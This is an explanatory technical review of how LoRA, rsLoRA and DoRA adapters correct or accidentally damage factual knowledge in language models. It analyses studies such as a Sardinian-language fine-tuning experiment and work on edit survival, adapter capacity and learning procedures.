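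For each update, Zhang and colleagues replaced a true answer with a plausible false one, such as Lyon for the capital of France. They trained LoRA adapters on 150 questions about the chosen fact, together with 400 questions about distant facts and 100 on other subjects. Then they tested facts between one and five steps away in the graph, where neighbouring facts share an entity. They sampled up to 30 at each distance and kept those the model had answered correctly before the update. The flip rate is the share of these that the model now got wrong:

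FR(d) = F(d) / C(d)

The flip rate is the share of facts a model originally answered correctly but got wrong after another fact was updated. Over about 139,000 tests, it was 38% for Qwen3.5-2B, 52% for Qwen3.5-9B, 34% for Qwen3.6-27B and 21% for Gemma-4-31B. In all four models, facts with popular answers flipped more often than facts with rare ones, whether the updated fact was itself popular or rare.

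Zhang and colleagues also state that popular knowledge is "more likely to be changed by a direct update". Their evidence is how often connected facts one to five steps away flipped, and they had not tried to change those facts. They checked whether each update made the false answer score highest among a set of candidates, but they don't report the success rate separately for popular and rare facts. FACTPROP therefore provides no evidence on whether a popular fact is easier or harder to correct with a direct update.

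Another of their conclusions is that updates to popular facts cause wider damage, most clearly in Qwen3.5-9B. Their own breakdown for that model, from an experiment with ten updated facts in each group, doesn't support this:

| Popularity of the updated fact | 1 step | 2 steps | 3 steps | 4 steps | 5 steps | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popular | 91% | 86% | 77% | 75% | 74% | 80.5% |
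| Average | 93% | 68% | 79% | 73% | 73% | 77.1% |
| Rare | 100% | 85% | 82% | 81% | 77% | 85.1% |

Updating rare facts did the most damage at four of the five distances, but each group had too few updates to conclude that the popularity of the updated fact made a difference.

In the table, a single false fact makes a model fail on three quarters of the facts five steps away, which may mean the training harmed its factual recall in general. Zhang and colleagues planned to check for this with 50 unrelated questions, but they give no scores. They also required an exact match with an accepted name, so a right answer in an unexpected form would count as a flip.

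The finding that popular answers flip more often is better supported, since it appeared in all four models, but its cause is unclear. Name similarity explains little of it, as its correlation with flipping was 0.05. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the kind of relation might matter. Popular answers such as countries probably come from a few common kinds of question, and questions of the same kind have overlapping keys, so an update to one would affect many others.

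Popularity was still useful for limiting the damage. Zhang and colleagues added a penalty for changing the model's output on 100 popular facts that had no path to the updated fact in the graph. This lowered the average flip rate in Qwen3.5-9B from 79.8% to 68.0%. Protecting 100 randomly chosen facts instead lowered it to 74.7%, and protecting rare ones lowered it to 71.6%. Since the graph didn't connect the protected facts to the update, the benefit must have come through weights that the facts share.

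### Hard to change and easy to damage

The two popularity results are compatible because a correction is harder to achieve than an accidental flip. Training corrects a fact only if it produces one particular answer under many wordings, while any wrong answer under one wording counts as an accidental flip. Zhang and colleagues used the same question before and after each update. The popular facts that Ma and colleagues edited also changed under a single wording, so a fact that flipped in FACTPROP might likewise have stayed the same under a different question.

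Clemente, Ben Houidi and colleagues (2025, *In Praise of Stubbornness*) taught GPT-2 and GPT-J models 2,000 facts, then new facts that either did or did not contradict what the models had learned. Under full fine-tuning, contradictory facts took twice as many passes through the data to learn. With LoRA and a fixed training schedule, the models learned them poorly. Training on contradictory facts also reduced accuracy on the original 2,000 far more. In the smallest model, accuracy on the old facts was about 93% after ordinary fine-tuning on 1,000 facts without contradictions. It fell below 60% after fine-tuning on contradictory facts, even when there were only 10 to 100 of them.

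In the detailed experiments, the models had learned the contradicted facts in an earlier round of fine-tuning. Beliefs from pretraining may behave differently, and these models are small and old. But the new training damaged the models' knowledge of facts it had not contradicted, so a model can resist a correction and lose other knowledge in the process.

In *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025) found a likely link between the two effects. They trained models on 1,320 short texts, one at a time, each with a chosen keyword. After training on a text that associated joy with the colour vermilion, the model also used "vermilion" to describe polluted water, sand and human skin. To measure this spillover, they divided the keyword's probability after training by its probability before, and averaged the ratio over unrelated prompts on the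 same theme.

The best predictor of spillover was the keyword's probability in its own text before training. Spillover occurred when that probability was below about one in a thousand, and there was very little above that. The pattern held in PaLM 2, Gemma and Llama models. It also held among texts that shared a keyword, so it wasn't just because some words are rarer than others.

In the one-matrix memory, an answer that starts with a lower probability needs more training steps, and every step also affects other prompts with overlapping keys. This may be why an unlikely answer would be hard to teach and why teaching it would damage other facts. If Seattle began at 0.0001% instead of 0.5%, the correction would take longer and would push more of the model's answers about other buildings towards Seattle.

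Sun and colleagues, however, reduced this spillover damage by 50% to 95% while the models still learned the new material. They used two methods, one that rewrites the training text and one that discards the largest parameter updates.

None of these experiments both tried to correct a set of facts and measured how often the same facts flipped by accident. Zhang and colleagues could do most of this with their existing data if they sorted their update success rates by popularity. They would also need to ask about each fact in several wordings, because that is how Ma and colleagues found the resistance.

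## Why might one adapter correct a fact that another gets wrong?

Two developers could train the imaginary model on the same sentences about the Space Needle and get different answers if they used different adapters. LoRA, rsLoRA and DoRA all freeze the pretrained weights and train a small modification to them, but they scale and apply it differently. In May 2026, the developer of a Sardinian language model reported that it gave an accurate biography of a famous footballer after training with rsLoRA, but a largely invented one after training with DoRA on the same data. The developer suggested that DoRA's design had protected what the model learned earlier. The adapters' formulas make this explanation doubtful, and the training settings suggest a simpler one.

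### Three update rules

LoRA replaces a pretrained weight matrix W₀ with

W = W₀ + γBA, where γ = α/r

Suppose W₀ turns d inputs into d outputs. B then has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and d columns, so BA has the same shape as W₀. BA is a sum of r outer products, where r is the rank. The developer chooses r and the constant α, and γ is the resulting scale. If d is 4,096, full fine-tuning trains 16.8 million numbers in W₀, while a rank-64 adapter trains about 524,000. Hu and colleagues start A with random numbers and B with zeros, so the adapter has no effect until training begins.

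rsLoRA changes only the scale:

γ = α/√r

Kalajdzievski (2023), in *A Rank Stabilization Scaling Factor for Fine-Tuning with LoRA*, derived this rule from the requirement that the adapter's outputs and gradients should neither grow nor shrink as the rank increases. The first step of plain gradient descent shows where the square root comes from. Let x be the input to the layer and g the slope of the loss with respect to its output. Since B starts at zero, one step with learning rate η gives B = −ηγg(Ax)ᵀ. On the same input, the adapter then changes the layer's output by

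γBAx = −ηγ²‖Ax‖²g

‖Ax‖² is a sum of r squares, so it grows in proportion to r, and the whole change grows in proportion to γ²r. LoRA sets γ to α/r, so γ²r equals α²/r and shrinks as the rank rises, while rsLoRA sets γ to α/√r, which keeps γ²r at α² for every rank.

Hu and colleagues concluded from tests on GPT-3 that a rank of one or two can be enough. Kalajdzievski argues that LoRA's scaling hid the benefit of higher ranks. When he fine-tuned Llama 2 at six ranks between 4 and 2,048, LoRA reached a similar loss at every rank, while rsLoRA's loss fell as the rank rose. LoRA at rank 4 could not match high-rank rsLoRA even with a higher learning rate, so the extra capacity mattered.

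At any single rank, though, rsLoRA is just LoRA with a larger α. At rank 256, for example, rsLoRA with an α of 256 has the same scale, 16, as LoRA with an α of 4,096.

DoRA treats the length and the direction of each column of the weight matrix separately. It starts from the matrix that LoRA would produce, V = W₀ + γBA, and computes each column of the final matrix as

w(j) = m(j) × v(j) / ‖v(j)‖

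Here v(j) is column j of V and ‖v(j)‖ is its length. Dividing v(j) by its length leaves only its direction. The magnitude m(j) is a trained number that sets the new length, and it starts at the length of the same column in W₀. *CrossVLA* (2026), a paper on robot control, writes the rule with LoRA's scale, α/r, inside V, and keeps one magnitude for each output instead of each input. The magnitudes add few parameters to an adapter. In that paper's rank-32 example, they raised the number of trained parameters from 33.55 million to 34.08 million.

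### A single prompt needs only rank one

A higher rank might seem to help an adapter overcome a stubborn belief, but rank one is enough to change the answer to any single prompt. In the one-matrix memory, Wk is the vector that the model retrieves for the Space Needle. Let v be a vector that would give Seattle the highest score. The update

ΔW = (v − Wk)kᵀ / ‖k‖²

makes (W + ΔW)k equal to v exactly, however far ahead Portland was. The update is a single outer product, so LoRA can produce it at rank one. Chen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, derive an update of this form for a transformer with one layer, and they note that it resembles the one ROME makes.

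Rank matters when one adapter has to make many changes at once. Suppose that each prompt needs some vector added to what the model retrieves, and that no prompt's key is a weighted sum of the other prompts' keys. The lowest rank that can make all these changes exactly is then the number of independent directions among the added vectors. Rank one is enough if a thousand buildings all need the same vector added, but a thousand unrelated corrections could require a rank in the hundreds. In practice, an adapter can fit more facts than its rank suggests, because the corrected answer only has to score highest and developers usually attach adapters to many matrices.

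Correcting a model's answer to one prompt does not guarantee that the model can reason from the new fact. Chen and colleagues trained one adapter on who was married to whom and another on where the spouses lived, using models with 3 billion to 70 billion parameters. With the two adapters combined, the models correctly answered less than 10% of questions about where a person's spouse lived. Their theory predicts this, because each update responds mainly to the prompt it was built for. However, they trained the adapters separately, whereas a developer correcting a set of facts would normally train one adapter on all of them.

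### DoRA can match any LoRA update

DoRA can use any A and B that LoRA might learn, with the same scale γ. If each magnitude m(j) equals ‖v(j)‖, the two lengths cancel, and column j of DoRA's matrix is v(j). The whole matrix is then W₀ + γBA, as in LoRA.

For example, the column (3, 4) has length 5. If the adapter adds (2, 8), LoRA's new column is (5, 12), which has length 13. DoRA's new column is about (1.9, 4.6) if the magnitude stays at 5, and exactly (5, 12) if training raises the magnitude to 13.

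DoRA can therefore reach every weight matrix that LoRA can reach at the same rank, except those with a column of zeros, which has no direction. DoRA can also match rsLoRA, which uses a different scale, because B can grow or shrink to compensate. DoRA can reach some matrices that LoRA can't, because its magnitudes can rescale each column separately. The same argument works for versions of DoRA that keep one magnitude per row.

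If DoRA fails to correct a fact that LoRA corrects at the same rank, suitable DoRA weights must exist, but training did not find them. The reason could be the scale, the learning rate, the length of training or the effect of DoRA's normalisation on the gradients. *DoRAN* (2025) identifies problems of this kind and proposes a modified DoRA. The modified method adds learnable noise to remove a singularity in the normalisation, a point at which the calculation breaks down, and generates the low-rank matrices with a small auxiliary network. The paper's theory implies that this method needs far fewer training examples.

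In *DoRA*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) aimed to match the learning capacity of full fine-tuning, not to protect a model's existing knowledge. *Scaling Down to Scale Up* (2023) explains that they had found that full fine-tuning tends to combine large changes in the weights' direction with small changes in their magnitude, or the reverse, while under LoRA the two grow together. DoRA trains magnitude separately, which lets it behave more like full fine-tuning. On LLaMA3-8B at rank 32, Liu and colleagues report an average of 85.2 across eight tests for DoRA and 80.8 for LoRA, so DoRA does not generally learn worse than LoRA.

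Other researchers expect DoRA to preserve knowledge. *CrossVLA* argues that DoRA can keep the directions learned in pretraining and adapt by changing the magnitudes. The formula allows this, but it also allows large changes in direction.

### The Sardinian experiment

In *LLiMba*, Ballore (2026) adapted Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small multilingual chat model, to Sardinian, a Romance language with about a million speakers. Ballore first continued the model's pretraining, updating all its weights on 11.5 million tokens of Sardinian and 2.4 million of Italian, Spanish, Portuguese and Catalan. Ballore then fine-tuned that model in five ways on the same 14,404 question-and-answer pairs, holding back 5% for evaluation. Most of the pairs were chat data that another model had translated into Sardinian.

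| Configuration | Rank | α | Scale γ | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | – | – | – | 0.00001 |
| LoRA | 64 | 128 | 2 | 0.0002 |
| rsLoRA | 128 | 128 | 11.3 | 0.00002 |
| rsLoRA | 256 | 256 | 16 | 0.00002 |
| DoRA | 256 | 256 | Not stated | 0.00002 |

In Ballore, the LoRA run used ten times the learning rate of the other adapters, and the scale changed along with the rank and the method. The comparison therefore doesn't isolate the adapter method and the rank, although Ballore presents it as doing so.

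Each model answered eleven prompts in Sardinian at temperature 0, so it always chose the most likely next token. Two prompts asked about facts that the fine-tuning data covered. One was about Gigi Riva (1944–2024), a footballer born in Leggiuno in northern Italy. He joined the Sardinian club Cagliari in 1963, led it to its only Italian league title in 1969–70, and scored 35 goals in 42 matches for Italy. The other was about *cantu a tenore*, a form of four-voice singing from central Sardinia. The voices are called boghe, bassu, contra and mesu boghe. UNESCO proclaimed it part of the world's cultural heritage in 2005 and added it to a formal list in 2008.

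| Model | Who was Gigi Riva? | What is *cantu a tenore*? |
|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen model | A Sardinian actor | Traditional singing with slow melodies |
| After continued pretraining | A very famous Italian footballer | Three singers and a player of the theorbo, a large lute |
| Full fine-tuning | A very famous Italian footballer, and Cagliari's best striker ever | Singers in three groups; UNESCO recognition in 2016 |
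| LoRA, rank 64 | Born in Tergu, Sardinia; nicknamed "the Sardinian Messi"; won the 1982 World Cup in Scotland | Four voices, wrongly labelled; recognition by the region of Sardinia in 2005 |
| rsLoRA, rank 128 | Born in Bari; a goalkeeper for Inter Milan; won the World Cup with that club in 1968 | Eight voices; from the southern plain of Campidano |
| rsLoRA, rank 256 | Born in Leggiuno in 1944; won the league with Cagliari; 35 goals in 42 matches for Italy | Four voices, correctly named; from central Sardinia; UNESCO recognition in 2005 |
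| DoRA, rank 256 | Born in Cagliari in 1947; played for Juventus and Milan; 308 goals in 526 matches | Four voices with names from classical music; Nobel Peace Prize in 2014 |

Ballore judged every statement in the rank-256 rsLoRA answer about Riva to be correct. DoRA's answer was wrong about his birth, his clubs and his nickname, and it added that Cagliari had renamed its stadium in his honour. It also contradicted itself, giving 308 goals in 526 matches as an average of almost five a match.

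rsLoRA at rank 256 did badly on a broader prompt about Sardinian culture. It produced several words that Ballore, a native speaker, could not find in any variety of the language. It even supplied a definition for one of them, "cungafròngias", as wooden cauldrons for cooking. At rank 128, rsLoRA inserted Chinese text into two of its eleven answers, which no other model did.

The answers are harder to compare because they differ in length. The continued-pretraining and full fine-tuning models described Riva in one or two sentences, which gave them little opportunity to make mistakes, while the four adapter models each wrote several paragraphs. When asked for the capital of Sardinia, a question with a short answer, every model except the original correctly answered Cagliari. But rsLoRA at rank 128 added that the city has more than 500,000 inhabitants, over three times the figure given at rank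 256.

### What the scores failed to reveal

These errors barely showed in the usual measurements. Ballore recorded the loss for three of the fine-tuned models and tested how well all the fine-tuned models translated 997 sentences. BLEU scores a translation from 0 to 100 by how many short word sequences it shares with a reference translation.

| Model | Training loss | Held-out loss | BLEU, English to Sardinian | BLEU, Italian to Sardinian |
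|---|---|---|---|---|
| After continued pretraining | – | – | 17.3 | 12.7 |
| Full fine-tuning | 1.19 | 1.11 | 21.0 | 16.5 |
| LoRA, rank 64 | Lost | Lost | 23.6 | 18.5 |
| rsLoRA, rank 128 | Not reported | Not reported | 25.3 | 19.6 |
| rsLoRA, rank 256 | 0.87 | 0.75 | 28.5 | 21.3 |
| DoRA, rank 256 | 1.08 | 0.98 | 23.0 | 17.7 |

rsLoRA at rank 128 had the second-best translation scores and some of the worst factual errors. DoRA had lower losses and higher BLEU scores than full fine-tuning, yet it invented far more about Riva. Overfitting doesn't explain this, since the held-out loss was slightly below the training loss in all three recorded runs.

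Neither measurement was designed to detect such mistakes. The loss is an average over millions of tokens, and Riva's birthplace takes up only a few of them. A model can lower its loss by getting better at Sardinian grammar and the style of a chat reply while still stating the wrong birthplace. The translation test doesn't measure factual recall, because each source sentence already contains the information the model has to express.

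### Did DoRA protect the model's earlier beliefs?

Ballore suggests that the model already had strong but partly wrong associations about Italian football and Mediterranean traditions. In this explanation, DoRA's magnitudes amplified those associations and its low-rank change of direction was too limited to redirect them, while rsLoRA was flexible enough to do so. Ballore describes this as an untested hypothesis.

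The part of the hypothesis about limited flexibility conflicts with the adapters' formulas. Both adapters had a rank of 256, so they had the same low-rank limit, and DoRA could have represented exactly the weights that rsLoRA learned. The hypothesis can hold only if it is about training, where DoRA's separate magnitudes may have made good weights harder to find.

A difference in scale could also explain the result. Neither the paper nor Ballore's project page states which scaling rule the DoRA run used. Ballore trained the adapters with Hugging Face's PEFT library, which, according to its documentation, uses the original LoRA rule of dividing α by the rank unless the developer turns on rsLoRA's rule, which divides by the square root of the rank. If Ballore left that option off for DoRA, DoRA's scale was 256/256 = 1, while rsLoRA's was 256/√256 = 16.

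A smaller scale slows learning. Developers usually train adapters with Adam, an optimiser that adjusts the step for each parameter, and Hu and colleagues note that changing α under Adam is roughly like changing the learning rate. Adam's first step moves every entry of B by about η, whatever the size of its gradient. On the same input, the adapter's output adds up r of these entries, each multiplied by an entry of Ax, and multiplies the total by γ. The first change in the output is therefore proportional to ηγr:

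| Adapter | η | γ | r | ηγr, relative to DoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoRA, if γ = α/r | 0.00002 | 1 | 256 | 1 |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 0.0002 | 2 | 64 | 5 |
| rsLoRA, rank 128 | 0.00002 | 11.3 | 128 | 5.7 |
| rsLoRA, rank 256 | 0.00002 | 16 | 256 | 16 |

The adapters' BLEU scores for translation into Sardinian follow the same order, with DoRA last. Ballore uses the scaling factors to explain the order of the LoRA and rsLoRA runs but leaves out DoRA, although a scale of 1 would correctly predict its last place. The calculation is only a rough guide because it covers one step, ignores the later training of A, and assumes that Ballore fine-tuned with a version of Adam, as in continued pretraining.

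The losses also suggest that DoRA had learned less overall. DoRA's training loss of 1.08 corresponds to a typical probability of 34% for each correct token, compared with 42% for rsLoRA's loss of 0.87. DoRA also fell behind on translation into Sardinian, where the model had no obvious false belief to preserve. If DoRA specifically preserved strong beliefs, it should have fallen behind mainly on facts that contradicted them.

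Slow learning does not explain everything. Full fine-tuning had an even higher loss, 1.19, but gave a short and accurate answer about Riva. Perhaps a model learns to write long biographies before it learns the facts, so a partly trained model invents more details than a model that has hardly changed. This would fit DoRA's result, but nobody has checked whether the same model goes through such a phase during training.

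rsLoRA at rank 128 is a problem for both explanations. It doesn't separate magnitude from direction, yet its answer about Riva was at least as inaccurate as DoRA's. Ballore in fact ranks the two inconsistently. One passage describes the rank-128 model as inventing more aggressively than DoRA, and others call DoRA the worst of all. The rank-128 model also had a larger ηγr than LoRA at rank 64 and translated better, but made worse factual errors.

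Ballore concludes that reliable factual answers need a rank between 128 and 256. But rsLoRA's scale also fell from 16 to 11.3 when the rank was halved, so this comparison doesn't isolate rank. A minimum rank also wouldn't explain why rank 128 did worse than rank 64. Correcting the answer to one prompt takes only a rank-one change, so rank 128 was high enough to hold the answer about Riva alone. But it could have been too low to hold Riva's facts along with thousands of other training pairs.

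### Were the errors old beliefs?

DoRA's errors about Riva are newly invented answers, one of the four possible outcomes of a correction. If DoRA had preserved an earlier belief about him, its answer should resemble one the model gave before fine-tuning. The original Qwen model described him as an actor, and the model after continued pretraining described him as a famous footballer. DoRA repeated neither the actor claim nor any other recorded error. Its answer included a birth in Cagliari, spells at Juventus and Milan, a grand nickname and a stadium, which are plausible guesses about a famous footballer associated with Sardinia.

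The hypothesis isn't ruled out, because the starting model might already have favoured Juventus if asked for Riva's club. Ballore asked only who Riva was, and the model's short answer named no club. Asking about each fact in several wordings, as Becker and colleagues did, would have shown whether the model had a consistent wrong belief about his club, birthplace or year of birth.

The Riva question is weak evidence about correcting a wrong belief, because the recorded answer before fine-tuning was vague but right, and the training mostly had to add details. *Cantu a tenore* is a better example, since the starting model gave a clearly wrong answer with three singers and a theorbo player. After fine-tuning, none of the five models mentioned the theorbo, and DoRA gave the right number of voices. DoRA's answer also mentioned a Nobel Prize, which might be a partly learned version of the UNESCO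 fact, with an international honour in place but the wrong name and year. If the old answer had been strongly protected, the theorbo player would more likely have remained.

All these comparisons come from one training run per configuration, and Ballore was the only person who assessed the answers. Another run with a different random seed might have ranked the adapters differently. Answers at temperature 0 can also exaggerate small differences between models. If one model gives Juventus a slightly higher probability than Cagliari and another does the opposite, each will name its more probable club every time, and the rest of the biography will depend on that club.

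### An experiment to separate scale, rank and decomposition

If DoRA used the default scale, Ballore's two runs at rank 256 fill only half of the comparison needed:

| At rank 256, α = 256 | γ = 1 | γ = 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Without separate magnitudes | LoRA: not run | rsLoRA: accurate about Riva |
| With separate magnitudes | DoRA: mostly invented | DoRA with rsLoRA's scaling: not run |

If scale caused the difference, ordinary LoRA at γ = 1 should invent facts much as DoRA did, and DoRA at γ = 16 should be about as accurate as rsLoRA. If DoRA's separate magnitudes caused it, changing the scale should make little difference, and both DoRA runs should do worse than the runs without them. The missing runs would be easy to set up, because PEFT has separate options for DoRA and rsLoRA's scaling. Ballore has released the starting model and fine-tuning data, and each fine-tuning run takes a few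 hours on a single consumer graphics card, according to the project page.

To isolate the effect of rank, a researcher would repeat all four runs at ranks 64 and 128, adjusting α to keep γ at 1 or 16. Under LoRA's rule, α would be 64 or 1,024 at rank 64. This makes twelve configurations, or 60 runs with five random seeds for each. Because a configuration that does badly at one learning rate may do well at another, the researcher should try several rates in a first round, then compare the models both at the same training loss and at the end of training.

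The test questions should cover a few hundred facts from the fine-tuning data. Before training, the researcher would ask the starting model about each fact in several wordings and note which wrong answers it gave consistently. After training, graders who didn't know which adapter had produced an answer would mark it as corrected, the original error or a newly invented one. The test would need both short questions and requests for full biographies, so that a model couldn't score well just by writing less.

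If Ballore's hypothesis is right, a model trained with DoRA should give the original wrong answer more often than one trained with rsLoRA at the same scale and training loss. The gap should be widest for the beliefs that the starting model held most firmly. If the DoRA model mostly gave new wrong answers instead, as it did about Riva, the cause would have to be something other than the protection of old beliefs.

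## What do controlled comparisons of adapters show?

Other researchers have varied the adapter, its rank or its position in the model more systematically than Ballore did. But most of them taught the model facts it had never seen, so there was no original answer to replace.

### How many edits survive further training

Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2026) came closest to testing overwriting in *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?* They used MEMIT and AlphaEdit to give three models between 100 and 10,000 new answers each. AlphaEdit confines the weight change to directions meant to leave other facts alone. They then fine-tuned the models on commonsense questions with LoRA, DoRA or full fine-tuning, and asked about the edited facts again. One answer that had been edited from Paris to Philadelphia became London after fine-tuning.

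The edits contradicted the models' earlier answers, but the fine-tuning taught nothing about the edited subjects and so did not contradict the edits. The experiment shows whether unrelated training weakens an implanted answer, not whether training a model to answer "Seattle" removes its earlier answer, "Portland". A belief from pretraining may also be harder to weaken than an edit, which is a recent and localised change.

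Cheng and colleagues report average losses of 38.10% for full fine-tuning, 28.71% for LoRA and 29.88% for DoRA. Each loss is a relative drop:

(S before − S after) / S before

S, the success rate, is how often the model gives the edited answer on zsRE, a set of factual questions. With 1,000 AlphaEdit edits in Llama2, for example, LoRA lowered S from 93.2% to 50.5%, a fall of 42.8 percentage points and a relative drop of 45.9%. The three headline figures average such drops over three models, two editing methods and three numbers of edits.

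Cheng and colleagues measured the drop in S separately from the share of edits that disappeared. In GPT-J with 1,000 MEMIT edits, LoRA lowered S by 14.7%, but only 5.5% of the successful edits turned into failures. If both measures counted success the same way, the share of failures could not be smaller than the net drop, so one of them probably gives credit for partly correct answers.

The two adapter figures also seem to have changed places. The paper's table of relative drops reverses the LoRA and DoRA columns, compared with its own table of success rates. Recalculating everything from the success rates gives 30.5% for LoRA, 28.7% for DoRA and 38.1% for full fine-tuning:

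| Model and editing method | LoRA | DoRA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, MEMIT | 19% | 18% | 3% |
| GPT-J, AlphaEdit | 25% | 30% | 6% |
| GPT2-XL, MEMIT | 46% | 45% | −2% |
| GPT2-XL, AlphaEdit | 43% | 39% | 73% |
| Llama2, MEMIT | 7% | 9% | 75% |
| Llama2, AlphaEdit | 43% | 30% | 74% |

The gap between LoRA and DoRA is weak evidence of a real difference because it depends largely on two of the eighteen settings. In those two, the success rate after DoRA equals the rate before it to the second decimal place, which may be a copying error. Without them, the success rate falls by 32% with DoRA and 31% with LoRA.

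Full fine-tuning either left the edits almost untouched or removed about three quarters of their success rate, so none of the six rows is close to its average of 38%. It did less damage than LoRA in nine of the eighteen settings and more in the other nine. Cheng and colleagues took their training settings from the original LoRA and DoRA papers instead of tuning them for each method, so the large losses could come from the size of the training steps as easily as from the number of weights trained.

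The type of training data also mattered. GPT-J's success rate on 100 MEMIT edits was 75.6% after DoRA training on HotpotQA, a factual question-answering dataset, compared with 89.9% after training on the commonsense questions.

Cheng and colleagues also tested placement. They fine-tuned only the edited layers of Llama2, or only the others, and concluded that either choice removes more edits than fine-tuning every layer:

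| Layers fine-tuned | Success with 100 edits | Success with 1,000 edits |
|---|---|---|
| All layers | 98% | 90.6% |
| Edited layers only | 66% | 57.8% |
| Other layers only | 72% | 60.3% |

The top row is doubtful because its two scores are exactly those the paper reports elsewhere for GPT2-XL after DoRA. For Llama2 with the same kind of edits, the scores in the main comparison are 48% to 66% with 100 edits and 49% to 57% with 1,000, depending on the fine-tuning method. Compared with those scores, fine-tuning only some layers removed no more edits than fine-tuning all of them.

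Fine-tuning moved the hidden states much further than editing had, and in a nearly perpendicular direction. Training that reversed an edit would move them in the opposite direction to editing, so the edits more likely disappeared because of a large general shift. Edits that survived had moved the hidden states further than those that disappeared.

### How many facts fit in an adapter

A rank-one update can change the answer to a single prompt, but a rank-one adapter can learn far more than one fact because developers attach it to many matrices. Pletenev, Marina and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter*, attached rank-one adapters to the feed-forward matrices of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The model has three such matrices in each of its 32 layers, so training could adjust 96 outer products. After ten passes through the data, the model had learned all the facts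 in a set of 500 and 98% of those in a set of 3,000.

When the researchers mixed in ten facts the model already knew for each of the 3,000 new ones, accuracy on the new facts fell to 48%. It was 99% when they added ten rewordings of each new question instead. Both training sets contained 33,000 examples, so the amount of training doesn't explain the difference. Pletenev and colleagues think the known facts only slowed learning, which is plausible because the adapter had to keep many existing answers in place while it changed others.

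Including known facts in the training data limited the damage to the model's recall of other facts. When the model learned ten new facts alone, it came to recall other facts less reliably at a rate of 0.245 and more reliably at a rate of 0.021. With ten known facts for each new one, the rates were 0.158 and 0.068. If a few answers dominated the training data, the model also tended to give them to unrelated questions. A developer who corrects the locations of many buildings to Seattle might therefore find the model answering "Seattle" to unrelated questions.

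These facts came from DBpedia, a database built from Wikipedia, and the model had not answered them correctly under any of ten different prompts. That group mixes facts the model knew nothing about with facts it had wrong, so there is no separate success rate for correcting wrong facts.

Back, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory*, tested new and contradictory facts separately. They trained LoRA adapters with ranks from 2 to 1,024 on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, using between 1,000 and 20,000 tokens of facts. The new facts came from PhoneBook, which pairs invented names with phone numbers, so the model has no earlier answer. The contradictory facts came from CounterFact, where the model usually has one.

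In both sets, performance at any fixed rank fell once the set grew too large, but higher ranks held more facts before this happened. Back and colleagues also divided the size of the largest set an adapter could hold by the number of parameters it trained. This ratio was highest at low ranks, so doubling the rank less than doubled what the adapter could store.

The CounterFact result is the best evidence here that a larger adapter can correct more beliefs at once, but the test is lenient because a correction passes as soon as the new answer is more probable than the old one. In the worked example with Portland and Seattle, that happens just after the two are equal at 28% each. A model could therefore get a perfect score even if the original answers were still easy to recover.

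Because adapters store facts most efficiently at low rank, it may help to split a large set of facts among several small adapters. On 64,000 tokens of PhoneBook entries, this worked better than one large adapter with the same total number of parameters, provided that the right small adapter was always active. In a separate test on recent scientific papers, accuracy dropped sharply when a text-similarity search chose the adapter, and could fall below that of a single adapter. If the adapters held corrections, choosing the wrong one would presumably bring back the original answer, since the frozen weights still produce it.

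The amount of text is much larger when developers update a model from the web. Öncel, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*, trained six models on pages that web crawls had collected after each model's knowledge cutoff, then asked true/false and multiple-choice questions about the news. Scores are macro-F1, an average over the possible answers that stops the most common one from dominating. For Llama-3.2-3B, they compared adapters with full continued pretraining:

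| Llama-3.2-3B | Score on events after the cutoff |
|---|---|
| Before the update | 0.484 |
| LoRA, rank 128 | 0.525 |
| LoRA, rank 256 | 0.534 |
| All weights trained | 0.540 |

The adapters did about as well as full training, given that repeating one Llama-3.2-3B run changed its score by 0.015. On events before the cutoff, all four models scored between 0.530 and 0.537.

Most of the tested events were new to the models, and the questions don't specifically test facts that the new pages contradicted. Still, a breakdown by question shows that the models lost roughly 0.6 correct answers for each one they gained, across 191 comparisons covering different models, learning rates and LoRA ranks. This happened with adapters too. Some of the changes are probably due to guessing, since a model that guesses on a true/false question is right half the time.

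### Why a procedure takes a larger change than a fact

High ranks nearly matched full training on the news, but Dennis, Shabahang and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Knowledge Is Not Low-Rank*, found a wide gap when they taught models to follow a procedure. In one experiment, Qwen2.5-3B learned from 1,912 example conversations to book a trip. The booking procedure has 14 steps, and at three of them the next step depends on what the customer has said. Two other language models then rated how well the trained model carried it out, on a scale from 1 to 5:

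| Judge | LoRA, rank 16 | Rank 32 | Rank 64 | Rank 128 | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.50 | 2.54 | 2.44 | 2.10 | 4.11 |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.69 | 3.64 | 3.48 | 3.10 | 4.32 |

The adapters almost always ended the conversation, but they skipped decisions or ended it too early. As in the Sardinian experiment, these failures did not show up in the loss, which was lower on held-out conversations for LoRA at rank 32 than for full fine-tuning.

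Dennis and colleagues attribute the gap to the number of directions over which the full fine-tuning update spreads. They subtracted the original weights from the fully fine-tuned ones and measured the effective rank of the difference, which roughly counts those directions. Across three procedures, the average effective rank was between 761 and 1,026. The best rank-128 approximation would capture only 43% to 51% of the change, measured by the sum of its squared entries.

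Learning a procedure plausibly requires a higher-rank update than learning a fact. An update that makes the model place the Space Needle in Seattle only has to add one vector to what the model retrieves. To book a trip, the model has to work out from the whole conversation which stage it has reached, and each stage requires a different next step, so the update has to add many independent vectors. LoRA fell furthest behind on the most complicated procedure, an insurance claim with 55 steps and 2,381 routes from start to finish.

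But 14 steps don't obviously require a thousand directions. Full fine-tuning doesn't limit the rank of its changes, so it may use many more directions than the task needs. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman, Portes and colleagues, 2024) found that full fine-tuning on code and mathematics also made changes with ranks 10 to 100 times those of typical adapters. Yet on programming instructions, LoRA at rank 256 matched full fine-tuning's best score, 0.498 to 0.497.

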